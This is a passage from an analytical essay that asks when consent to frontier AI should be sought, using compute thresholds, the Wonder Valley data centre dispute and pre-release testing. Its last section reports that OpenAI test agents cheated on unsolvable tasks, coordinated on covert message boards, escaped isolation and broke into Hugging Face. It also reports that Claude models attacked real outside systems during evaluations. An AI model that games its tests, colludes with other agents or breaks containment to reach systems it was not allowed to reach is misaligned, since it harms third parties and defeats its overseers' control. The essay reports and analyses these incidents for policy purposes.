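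Notice of a run also does not guarantee that the regulator will learn what the model does later. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into another firm's systems in July 2026, Gao reported. The AI Office did not yet have its powers then, so the complaint is better evidence about the old arrangements than the new ones.

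California and New York also use training compute to define which models they regulate. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish information about a new model by the time they release it, and the largest companies must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires developers to get permission to train a model, and the public would get most of its information when the model is released.

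### Approval under the draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written to show how governments could carry out a prohibition like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence. Member countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller runs would have no oversight. Anyone could keep using existing models, but post-training on each would be limited to 10²³ FLOP.

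For a run that needs approval, the country would send an international technical body all the training code and data, with an estimate of the FLOP, before training begins. Inspectors from the United States and China at the data centre would check that the developer used only techniques on an approved list. Both would have to agree in writing before the run could start, and either could demand changes. The technical body could then ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities.

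The draft treaty's approval requirement is much closer to FPIC's timing rule than the EU notice is. The developer would have to submit a request with detailed information before training, and if officials refused, the model would never be trained. Officials would also approve in advance a set of small changes that the developer might make during the run, which is a sensible way to handle the question of how large a change must be to require a new request.

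Scher and his colleagues would prefer to regulate what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they use computation as a substitute. They also want to stop well short of the danger because nobody knows where it begins. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. If a company has already trained a dangerous model, governments have to control every use of it as well as the training of new ones, which Scher and his colleagues expect to be more invasive than controlling training alone. Their argument therefore favours deciding before training rather than before release, even for people who would choose a different threshold.

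By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. Under the treaty, people could keep using those models, but nobody could train another of the same size. The drafters defend the low threshold as a buffer against better algorithms, and note that naval and nuclear treaties have also set limits below what countries already had. But as with the mineral claims in British Columbia, companies that trained models before the rule took effect would keep what they had gained.

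Scher and colleagues acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. The world would go without the benefits of more capable AI, perhaps for decades. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor computing and track researchers, but think that a company in sole control of superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. In their view, even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies accepting these drawbacks. Readers who think the risk is far lower, or who expect advanced AI to save many lives soon, will weigh the drawbacks differently, and that disagreement is a reason to ask more people for consent than the treaty would require.

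### Two governments would decide

The treaty's top body, the Executive Council, would at first consist of only the United States and China. They would appoint the head of the technical body, and each could veto its decisions. Other countries could take part in debates if the council invited them. The director-general could change the compute thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments agreed to keep it.

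The drafters chose this arrangement because most frontier development takes place in those two countries, and an agreement would fail without both of them. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is a strong practical reason to include both governments, but it does not show that either could consent for anyone else. A person in Nairobi or Jakarta would have no say in a run that American and Chinese inspectors approved. The draft would allow that person's government to negotiate for a seat on the council, but the drafters expect seats to go to countries with bargaining power.

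National legislatures might have to ratify the treaty, which would give some publics an indirect voice in the prohibition as a whole but not in individual runs. Public decisions on individual runs would be difficult anyway, because the training data that inspectors need to see may contain trade secrets, medical records or classified material. The treaty would let officials examine the data under supervision but forbid them to remove it. Members of the public asked to approve the same run would have to rely on a summary and on someone they trust to confirm that it is accurate.

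The public also has no clear role in ending the prohibition, although the Statement on Superintelligence makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for doing so. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions: a successful record in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), expert consensus on methods, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues do not list public agreement. They say the details are open to debate, so the omission may not be deliberate, but anyone who wanted to turn the treaty into a consent rule would have to add public agreement as a condition.

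### Four minutes to the first threshold

A worked example shows why the rule has to apply before the run. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is close to the speed of Nvidia's H100, the chip that the treaty uses as its unit of measurement. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume that the company gets 40% of their top speed. The cluster then performs

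100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

Dividing each threshold by that rate gives the time the cluster takes to reach it.

| Training FLOP | Rule that applies above it | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft treaty: approval needed | About 4 minutes |
| 10²³ | Draft treaty: ban on post-training an existing model | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty: ban on training | 7 hours |
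| 10²⁵ | EU: presumed systemic risk, notice to the Commission | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁶ | California: frontier model | 29 days |

The public could not make a decision in four minutes, or even in three days. The village councils in the Niyamgiri hills took more than a month to decide on one mine, and the cluster would pass all five thresholds in that time. If a company asked for consent only when crossing a threshold, it would have to either leave 100,000 chips idle while it waited or continue training and present people with a finished model.

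The EU's two-week limit looks generous by the same arithmetic. A company that made its estimate on the morning the run began and took the full two weeks to notify the Commission would have done 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by then, nearly five times the threshold. It would probably have breached the duty to notify without delay, but the two-week limit alone does not ensure that the Commission learns of the model before it is largely trained.

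Consent would therefore have to be given to the plan for the run. Companies already plan these runs in enough detail to include an estimate of total compute in their request. The draft treaty also involves its inspectors at the planning stage.

But a plan can change during the run. Suppose the company obtained no consent because it meant to stop at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold, and then decided to continue because the results were good. It would cross the threshold less than 14 hours later. The European Commission expects companies to monitor their use of computing power throughout the run and notify it when they learn that they will exceed the threshold. A consent rule would also require the company to stop at the planned total, save a copy of the model and ask for consent to continue. Pausing a run is technically easy, so the main expense would be the idle chips, though the company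 could use them for other work while it waited.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed that companies give notice before the run starts, when they commit resources to pretraining. That would suit FPIC better than notice just before the run, because the company might still be able to change its plan at reasonable cost. But the moment of commitment is harder for outsiders to identify, and Erben and colleagues want more clarity about how certain a company must be that it will exceed the threshold.

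### How well FLOP measures what people would be agreeing to

Training compute is useful to regulators because a company can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check it. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small companies and universities. Erben and colleagues call training compute the best available proxy for a model's capabilities before release. A consent rule needs a measure with these features too, because the people affected have to know which runs they are entitled to decide on.

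People asked to agree to a training run would want to know what the model will be able to do, but the same number of operations can produce very different models, partly because algorithms improve. The EU adopted its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in June 2024. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. At that pace, a developer in June 2026 could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model from two years earlier with 10²⁵ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and would not have to give notice on the basis of computation.

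Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. People who had agreed to a rule based on the old methods would have had little warning.

Post-training improves a model's abilities with little compute. The EU counts that compute towards the model's total, so a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP can cross the notice threshold through post-training alone, but a model already above the threshold can improve a great deal without further notice. The draft treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP for existing models is stricter, but its definitions seem to apply the limit to each run and leave unclear whether a developer could carry out several runs in succession, each just below the limit. If so, a consent rule copied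 from the treaty would need to count those runs together.

Neither threshold counts computation at the time of use. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 often give better answers when they use more of it. The 200-billion-parameter model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes, or 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A response of 1,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and one of 100,000 tokens takes 100 times as much. The longer response may solve a problem that the shorter one does not, but the training total is 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in both cases. Years after anyone agreed to the training run, the model's owner could therefore make it more capable, in effect, by using more computation for each answer or running many copies together.

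Erben and colleagues accept that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. They cite reasoning at the time of use, training on text written by other models, and frequent updates that make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. They add that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, also acknowledge that it depends on AI development continuing to need a great deal of computation. They thought it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could do much to advance superintelligence simply by being used. That judgement quickly became dated, as companies now use their models for a growing share of AI research.

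Thresholds can still be useful. Erben and colleagues recommend them as a filter to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, with regular updates. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and in 2026 its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the 10²⁵ figure as under review. A rough filter is probably good enough for deciding where a small regulator should spend its time.

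A filter for the most advanced models works less well for consent, because it moves with the field. The European Commission explicitly does not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level. If dozens of companies pass 10²⁵ FLOP, officials might raise the threshold to keep the list short, and a model that once needed scrutiny would no longer need any, although it could do as much harm as before. The draft treaty would instead lower its thresholds as algorithms improve, so that the limit stays near the same level of capability. People who want a say over what AI can do to them, rather than over whoever is in the lead, would need a threshold like the treaty's.

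Lowering the threshold is also difficult, because it would soon cover ordinary computers. Under the treaty, any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues set the limit high enough that individuals would rarely own so many chips, and low enough that an illegally large run on unmonitored chips would be impractically slow. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to do 10²² FLOP and two years to do 10²⁴, or about five years at 40% utilisation. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the limit has to shrink at the same pace, from 16 chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two, and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor individual chips, and eventually home computers, which the drafters consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

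### Restricting research as well

The treaty would also slow progress in algorithms. Countries would restrict research that could make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on training methods that evade monitoring and on better AI chips. The technical body would classify such research as controlled, which researchers could do under monitoring, or prohibited. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate models or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

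Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They defend it as technically necessary because capability comes from both computation and algorithms, so progress would continue through one if only the other were limited. This argument seems right, if incomplete. As algorithms improve, a fixed computation threshold will allow more capable systems than people agreed to. Without restrictions on research, the only options are to keep lowering the threshold or to accept those systems.

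The restriction would also move refusal back to the research stage, which is when the Saami Council objected to SCoPEx. The council knew what the Harvard team was working towards because the team had described it. Someone studying how models learn may not know whether an idea will cut training costs by 5% or 90% until they try it, so a duty to ask first would cover many experiments that produce no major advance. The drafters recognise that scientists may make prohibited discoveries by accident, and want a secure way to report and contain them. That precaution is reasonable, but it applies only after the discovery, when it is too late to refuse consent to the research.

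Supporters can point to two precedents. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed not to perform certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Asilomar is the more encouraging precedent for prior consent because the researchers paused before doing the work, but the agreement was among scientists, and the wider public had no vote.

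Checking that researchers comply with the research ban may be the hardest part of the plan. Large clusters are easier to detect because they use as much electricity as a town, whereas research on training methods needs little more than a few people and a modest number of chips. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized runs they approve. Scher still called verification of the ban one of the plan's weak points in his 2025 talk. A consent rule for research would have the same weakness, because the people entitled to refuse an experiment would usually depend on the researcher to tell them about it.

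## Data centres: when the capacity to scale up is built

A data centre is much harder to hide than an experiment because its owner needs land, water and power, and usually needs permission for each. Officials therefore make several decisions before any model exists, and people could give or refuse consent at each one. In Alberta, the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation has argued for two years that officials made such decisions without it.

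### Wonder Valley

In December 2024 the Canadian investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary announced Wonder Valley, a $70 billion AI data centre campus, together with the province and the Municipal District of Greenview. It would use 7.5 gigawatts of power, mostly from local natural gas. *O’Leary Data Centre Megaproject Faces Two New Applications for Judicial Reviews* (MacPherson, 2026) puts the figure at nine gigawatts. The site is an industrial park near the Smoky River, in territory that the Nation's ancestors agreed to share with the Crown under Treaty 8 in 1899. The Nation's members hunt, fish and trap in the area and rely on the river for drinking water.

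Chief Sheldon Sunshine wrote an open letter to Alberta's premier on 13 January 2025, titled *Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation Concerns over AI Data Centre in Traditional Territory*. He complained that the Nation had learned of the project from press releases, "without any prior notice, never mind free prior and informed consent". He asked the province to stop using the territory in this way until it had that consent.

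Appel (2026) reported in *O'Leary data centre faces setback in court* that O'Leary's company wrote to Sunshine on 3 December, less than a week before the announcement, to ask for a meeting. This seems to have been the developer's first approach. It hardly changes the complaint, because the Nation had no chance to influence the plan in a few days, and the technology minister's staff had already been helping O'Leary's team with Alberta's rules for several months.

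The dates below come mainly from Appel, Walker's *O’Leary Digital appeal adds new front* (2026), and the Alberta Environmental Appeals Board's *Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation v Designated Director under the Water Act* (2026).

| Date | Step | Contact with the Nation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to August 2021 | Province prepares to transfer the land to Greenview | Province consults it on the transfer, which it opposes |
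| February 2024 | Greenview gets a preliminary certificate for 24 million cubic metres of water a year | None directly |
| 21 November 2024 | Province decides that a licence for 6 million cubic metres needs no consultation | None |
| 3 December 2024 | Announcement less than a week away | Developer asks for a meeting |
| 28 January 2025 | No formal step | First meeting with the developer |
| 10 February 2025 | Greenview applies for the smaller licence | Minister writes four days later that nobody has applied |
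| March 2025 | Greenview agrees to sell land to the company and transfer the licence | None reported |
| 7 April 2025 | Province issues the licence | Nation gets a copy at a meeting two days later |
| April 2026 | Province exempts the project from an environmental impact assessment | Nation challenges this in court in September |
| October 2026 | Consultation on the project plans under way | Nation challenges the limit of 15 working days to respond |

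Sources date the land transfer to 2021, 2022 or 2024, possibly because the land changed hands in parcels. Construction has not begun. According to *Alberta's Data-Centre Rush* (factsmtr, 2026), the company first planned to start in 2026 but now expects to start in 2029, and by June 2026 it had not applied for approval to generate power. Workers were already clearing trees by then.

### "No project", then a water licence

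When the Nation asked about the plan, officials and the company both said there was nothing to consult about yet. In January 2025 a government spokesman said that nobody had submitted an application for Wonder Valley and that any water licence would depend on "appropriate consultation with First Nations" (The Tyee's *AI Plans Face Indigenous Opposition*, 2025). That month Paul Palandjian, an executive at O'Leary's company, told Sunshine that there was "no project". Greenview applied for the water licence 13 days after the two met and received it within eight weeks.

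The economist Andrew Leach defended the first of these answers in an interview in Geothermal Canada's *Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation asks for consultation on AI data centre* (2025). He argued that an announcement could not by itself affect treaty rights, and that the duty to consult would arise if the province permitted construction or put major public funding behind it. He has a point, because a First Nation that studied every such announcement in detail would waste a great deal of work. Reevely (2025) found in *The truth about Wonder Valley, Kevin O’Leary’s data-centre dream* that three earlier projects for the same site, all for turning natural gas into fuels or chemicals, came to nothing. But the water licence is a real permit, and the province issued it without consulting the Nation.

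The province's reason was the amount of water. It had told Greenview that taking 24 million cubic metres a year would require consultation with the Nation. Greenview then asked about 6 million, and the province's consultation office took six days to decide that the effects would be negligible. Greenview and the province told the appeals board that 6 million cubic metres was about 0.0556% of the river's yearly flow. Even 24 million would be only about 0.22%, so the river may be in less danger than the Nation fears, at least outside a drought.

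However, the smaller licence is temporary. The province will cancel it if it grants the full amount, and Greenview described the water as the first step in developing the site. If officials judge each part of a project only by its own effects, a developer can avoid consultation by seeking approval for one part at a time. FPIC's rule on disclosing a project's entire scope would make this harder.

The Nation had listed 57 concerns about water earlier, during the talks on the land transfer, and it says officials promised to consider them when particular projects applied under the Water Act. Nobody consulted the Nation when Greenview applied, and the Nation later appealed against the licence. It told the appeals board that, if consulted, it would have gathered evidence by visiting the site, interviewing elders and hiring experts. Greenview replied that the Nation had had more than seven months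 to do this since the dispute over its standing began. That was probably enough time for a technical report, but the Nation would have had to pay for it while carrying a $19 million deficit from a wildfire, and the licence was already in force. In April 2026 the board dismissed the appeal because the Nation had not provided evidence that the licence would affect it directly.

Splitting the project between a municipality and a company made it harder to tell when it had begun. In August 2025 Palandjian wrote that O'Leary had neither applied for nor received any permits. This was literally true, because Greenview held the water licence. But Greenview's March 2025 contract with the company, O'Leary Digital, required Greenview to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to obtain a licence and transfer it to the company. The Nation found out about this only in December 2025, when the company asked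 a court to throw out the Nation's lawsuit on the ground that the company had a direct stake in the licence. As with the KSM mine in British Columbia, the developer's account of how far the project had advanced depended on what it needed at the time.

In August 2026 Justice Johal let the lawsuit go ahead and called the company's interest in the licence "contingent and speculative". The company had shown the court only five readable pages of a 59-page contract. Fasken's *Dispute Over AI Data Centre Water Rights Continues* (2026) warns developers that relying on others to obtain their permits carries such risks.

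Palandjian says the company has consulted in good faith from the start. O'Leary Digital announced in February 2026 that it had begun engaging with Indigenous communities. But two months earlier, Greenview's head of industrial development had told Reevely that, as far as he knew, formal consultations had not started.

Weisberg (2026) reported in *Kevin O'Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation* that the Nation now has three court cases under way. One concerns the water licence, and the court expected to hear it in December 2026. The others concern the exemption from environmental assessment and the province's decision to consult at the "lowest possible level". A limit of 15 working days would fail FAO's test, which excludes timelines imposed from outside. Sunshine's letter demanded consent, but the lawsuits rest on the duty to consult, and Alberta has no counterpart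 to British Columbia's law on the UN declaration. The Nation will therefore not gain a right to refuse even if it wins all three cases.

### Local effects and AI capability

A community asked to accept a data centre might be agreeing to the building's effects on its surroundings, such as water use, noise and gas-fired power. It might also be agreeing to the AI that the building will make possible. Sunshine's objections are almost entirely about the building's effects. He has raised drought, waste heat, traplines and the way officials treated the Nation. In the letter, he came closest to discussing AI itself when he worried that foreign investors might own the data centre. He has also said that the Nation supports responsible development, so it might accept a better plan for the same building without taking a position on whether companies should develop more capable AI.

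Canadian procedures are also about local and environmental effects. Alberta excused Wonder Valley from an environmental impact assessment because of the site's existing water and power systems, but said that other assessments must come before permits (CBC News' *AI data centre proposed by Kevin O'Leary exempt*, 2026). Alberta's proposed siting rules would prohibit building a data centre of 10 megawatts or more within 600 metres of a home unless the homeowner agreed (Government of Alberta's *AI data centres in Alberta*). This would give homeowners a real power of consent, but the rule is concerned with the sight and noise of a nearby data centre.

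CTV News' *First Nation calling on feds to review Kevin O'Leary's plan* (2026) reported that the Nation asked for a federal review in June 2026. Federal officials had recently ended their assessments of two other Alberta data centres at an early stage. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Mihta Askiy Data Center Project* (2026) explained that harm within federal jurisdiction, such as harm to fish, migratory birds or Indigenous peoples, would be limited or addressed by other measures. The environment minister cannot order a review of a project once work on it has substantially begun.

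The Woodland Cree First Nation is leading the Mihta Askiy project, which is good evidence that a First Nation can want a data centre on its territory, but weak evidence that its members support developing superintelligence. Relations elsewhere are worse. In late 2026 an energy company apologised to Bigstone Cree Nation over a proposed gas plant and data centre near Wabasca (Khanna, 2026, *Energy firm apologizes to Bigstone Cree Nation*). If Bigstone refused that project, its refusal would be equally weak evidence of its members' views on AI.

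A people could refuse a data centre because it opposes the AI that would run there, much as the Saami Council opposed geoengineering. Under FPIC, this refusal would be as valid as one based on concerns about water, since a people does not have to justify keeping a project off its land. But it would have little effect on AI, because the developer could build elsewhere. O'Leary Digital is already planning a second 7.5-gigawatt campus in Utah. Enough local refusals might slow the growth of computing power, but only as a by-product of separate decisions about land and water.

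A local agreement has even less to do with AI capability. The Nation can accept risks to its own river, but it has no authority to accept the risks of a new AI model on behalf of people in other countries, and nobody has asked it to.

### Money spent and money promised

Reevely reported that by December 2025 Greenview had spent more than $70 million preparing the industrial park. A newly paved road led into the site, but O'Leary's company had not completed the land purchase and seemed to have no tenant. The spending is only a thousandth of the project's planned cost, so it is a weak argument for finishing Wonder Valley. The money matters much more to Greenview, which has seen three projects fail at the site and also applied for the water licence. Fairly small early costs can therefore give a public body a strong interest in approval well before the developer has much to lose.

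Most of the money for Wonder Valley is still unspent, so this is a relatively good time to ask for consent. Much of the industry is further along. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as of late October 2026, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, and because of the unrelated items, the share for data centres is smaller.

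A lease that a company cannot cancel affects later decisions in much the same way as the sunk costs of a mine. The company has not yet paid the rent, but it will owe it whatever anyone decides about the building. Suppose a company is considering a lease at $1 billion a year and expects to earn $1.3 billion a year by training new models there, while causing $0.4 billion a year of harm to other people. Before the company signs, a fair official would refuse permission, because 1.3 − 1 − 0.4 = −0.1. After it signs, the official has to compare training, worth 1.3 − 0.4 = 0.9, with an empty building, worth nothing, and would approve.

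### The general-purpose objection

Data centre developers can object to the comparison with an empty building because the same chips can train a new model or run existing ones for customers. Approving a data centre therefore does not settle what anyone will train there. *O'Leary Digital Forms Joint Venture* (2026) describes the company's campuses as suitable for both large-scale AI and cloud computing. The company plans to design Wonder Valley before looking for a tenant, so it cannot yet tell the Nation which models would run there.

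This is a good argument against treating a data centre as the start of any particular model, and the history of the site supports it. When the province consulted the Nation on the land transfer in 2020 and 2021, Greenview was preparing the land for heavy industry. Its head of industrial development did not yet know that the project would be a data centre, so nobody could sensibly treat an agreement about that land as an agreement about AI.

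The objection is weaker against the claim that building data centres makes larger training runs possible. Wonder Valley's first phase would have 1.4 gigawatts, according to Alberta Native News' *First Nation says it wasn’t consulted on celebrity businessman’s proposed data centre*. If each H100 chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is enough for roughly 930,000 chips. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example took 29 days to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The first phase could reach it in about three days, and the full 7.5 gigawatts in about 14 hours. Newer chips would be faster. The owner might never use the site this way, but training at this speed requires data centres of this size.

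Late consent is also more practical for a data centre than for a mine, because a data centre has other uses and a mine has no comparable second use. In the lease example, suppose the company could earn $1.1 billion a year by running existing models, with no additional harm. The official would then compare $0.9 billion for training with $1.1 billion for the alternative, and would refuse the training even though the lease was already signed. A developer who says that a data centre has many uses therefore has a weak case for saying later that refusing one of them would waste the building.

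This works only if running existing models is worth nearly as much as training new ones. If a rule stopped all five companies from training larger models at once, they would have a lot of capacity to fill with existing ones, and prices would probably fall. Lenders who expected each generation of models to bring in more money would also press for training to resume.

### Consent to the building and consent to its use

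Both the building and its use should require consent, but at different times and from different people. None of the Canadian procedures separates the two this way, so this is an inference from the FPIC rules and what happened at Wonder Valley.

The people who will live with a data centre should decide on it before the land changes hands or officials allocate water, whichever comes first. For Wonder Valley, that moment passed years ago. The Nation could still have a real choice before construction, but it would not meet FAO's definition of "prior". The developer should tell the community what it expects to use the data centre for, even if it can only give a range of possibilities, because the purpose is part of the project's scope and some people will care about it.

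A decision on AI capability would have to involve a much wider group, and would make most sense once there is a plan to use the computing power for a particular purpose. In a rented data centre, the developer could ask for consent before it signs a tenant. Tania Tsoneva, an infrastructure researcher at CBRE Investment Management, told Reevely that data centres are much easier and cheaper to finance once they have long contracts with technology companies. A request before the contract would therefore usually come before most of the spending. Companies that build for themselves have no such contract and would need to ask when they assign the capacity internally.

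One agreement at that point could not cover a 30-year lease, because a company that signed in 2026 would still be using the building in 2056 for models that nobody can describe today. It would be more sensible to approve the building for running existing models and require a new request before each large training run. If governments adopted the draft treaty, its inspectors would already be monitoring the chips and could check compliance.

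Training can be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers. A company could also run an existing model in the building to design and test its successor. A permit limited to existing models would have to specify whether either activity is allowed.

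## Testing and release: the 2026 break-ins and ChatGPT

Asking the public about an AI model at release would let the company describe what the model does to people who are about to start using it, but it would come too late for any harm done in testing. In 2026, several models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind the largest of these break-ins, so a company that asked only at release would never have asked the public about such a model.

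### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack by giving tens of thousands of agents exercises in exploiting software flaws. Each agent was a copy of a model that carried out a task on a computer by itself. OpenAI ran the agents without some of the safeguards in its products to find out the most the models could do. It also tried to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another.

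Some of the exercises had no solution, and many agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found a place to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) first reported that the agents wanted the solutions to the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

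Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them six days on its premises and more than a thousand transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their figures are estimates. But OpenAI's account agrees with theirs on the main events.

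The problems had begun during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message between agents to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about the agents' message board. OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board and had regained internet access. Anyone asked to consent to the July tests would have needed to know about these earlier events, whose importance OpenAI had not yet understood.

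OpenAI called the main model "pre-release", then said a week later that it was a research prototype "never intended for public release". GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, seems to have already been released, since OpenAI contrasted it with the pre-release model. If developers had to ask for the public's consent only before a release, OpenAI would never have had to ask about the prototype.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

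After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. By September it had found four incidents in which a Claude model entered real outside systems. An outside contractor had built all the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

| Incident | Release status of the model | Outsiders affected |
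|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Main model never meant for release; GPT-5.6 Sol apparently released | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services |
| Attack on a company with the same name as the fictional target | Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model | That company, which lost user data and records |
| Malicious package in a public software library | Claude Mythos 5, offered to selected partners from June 2026 | 15 systems that installed it, and a security company's database |
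| Break-in at an unrelated company | Internal research model, unreleased | The company |
| Break-in of January 2026 | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic later released | Third parties that Anthropic has not named |

Anthropic regularly runs these tests before it releases a model. It has not dated every run, so Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 may already have been available when it was tested. Either way, the harm came from testing, and an organisation could be harmed without being a customer. A public vote on whether to release Mythos 5 would not have covered a test in which it attacked a third party's database.

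Anthropic also could not have asked the victims individually, because it did not know who they would be. Security firms normally get the owner's written permission before trying to break into a system. Here the intended targets were fictional, so there was nobody to ask. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Permission to risk an escape would have had to come from a body acting for everyone with a computer online.

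Agreement after the event is a poor substitute for prior consent. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face cooperated with OpenAI's investigation, and that its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for publication of the details and $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences. These requests resemble the remedies in FAO's manual, but FAO would also require a new agreement before the work continued. OpenAI deactivated the prototype and tightened its controls, but it did not promise to get outsiders' agreement before testing the next model.

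### Would better isolation be enough?

A more obvious remedy is to isolate the tests properly. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar argues that the Hugging Face break-in was "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and that long-established security practices still determine the outcome. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned. OpenAI also reported that a misconfiguration at Irregular, a testing company that Anthropic also uses, had given OpenAI's models internet access.

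The argument is persuasive for these cases. It is clear without a referendum that a test network should not be open to the internet, and closing it would have protected even people who had never heard of the tests. The plan might have passed a consent process without anyone noticing the faulty connection.

Isolation is a less complete answer to the OpenAI case, because the agents there had no direct connection and got out through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI's repairs in early July then failed to keep them in. Testers also sometimes give models internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave it internet access in a separate test. A realistic test can reveal more about a model than a sealed one,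 but outsiders bear part of the risk. At present, the developer or the tester decides how much risk is acceptable.

Target Malaria kept its mosquitoes in a secure laboratory and sought the consent of neighbours, who could visit and judge the precautions for themselves. An AI test has no such neighbours, so a legislature or regulator would probably have to set conditions for whole classes of test, though this is an inference from the mosquito case. Such approval would be much further from FPIC than the neighbours' signatures were.

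An agreement might allow a test on condition that the model attacks only named systems. Anthropic researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident from points close to the harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its input, but in only 40% when three more steps of its own work followed the reminder. Opus 4.7 responded better to clues that its attack was unauthorised. These are replays of a few unusual runs, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, but they are a good reason to enforce such a condition through network controls as well as instructions.

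In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply to the real world.

### Testing as a source of information

Anthropic says it tests models before release "precisely because we don't yet know what" they can do. The decision to test therefore needs to be separate from the decision to release, as with geoengineering experiments. People, or a body acting for them, could first approve the purpose and containment of the tests, and decide on release once they had the results.

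Test results can also give false reassurance. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. At the end of July, Anthropic attributed the break-ins mainly to faulty test arrangements. It said the models had been told that everything was simulated and that it was arguably reasonable for them to believe this.

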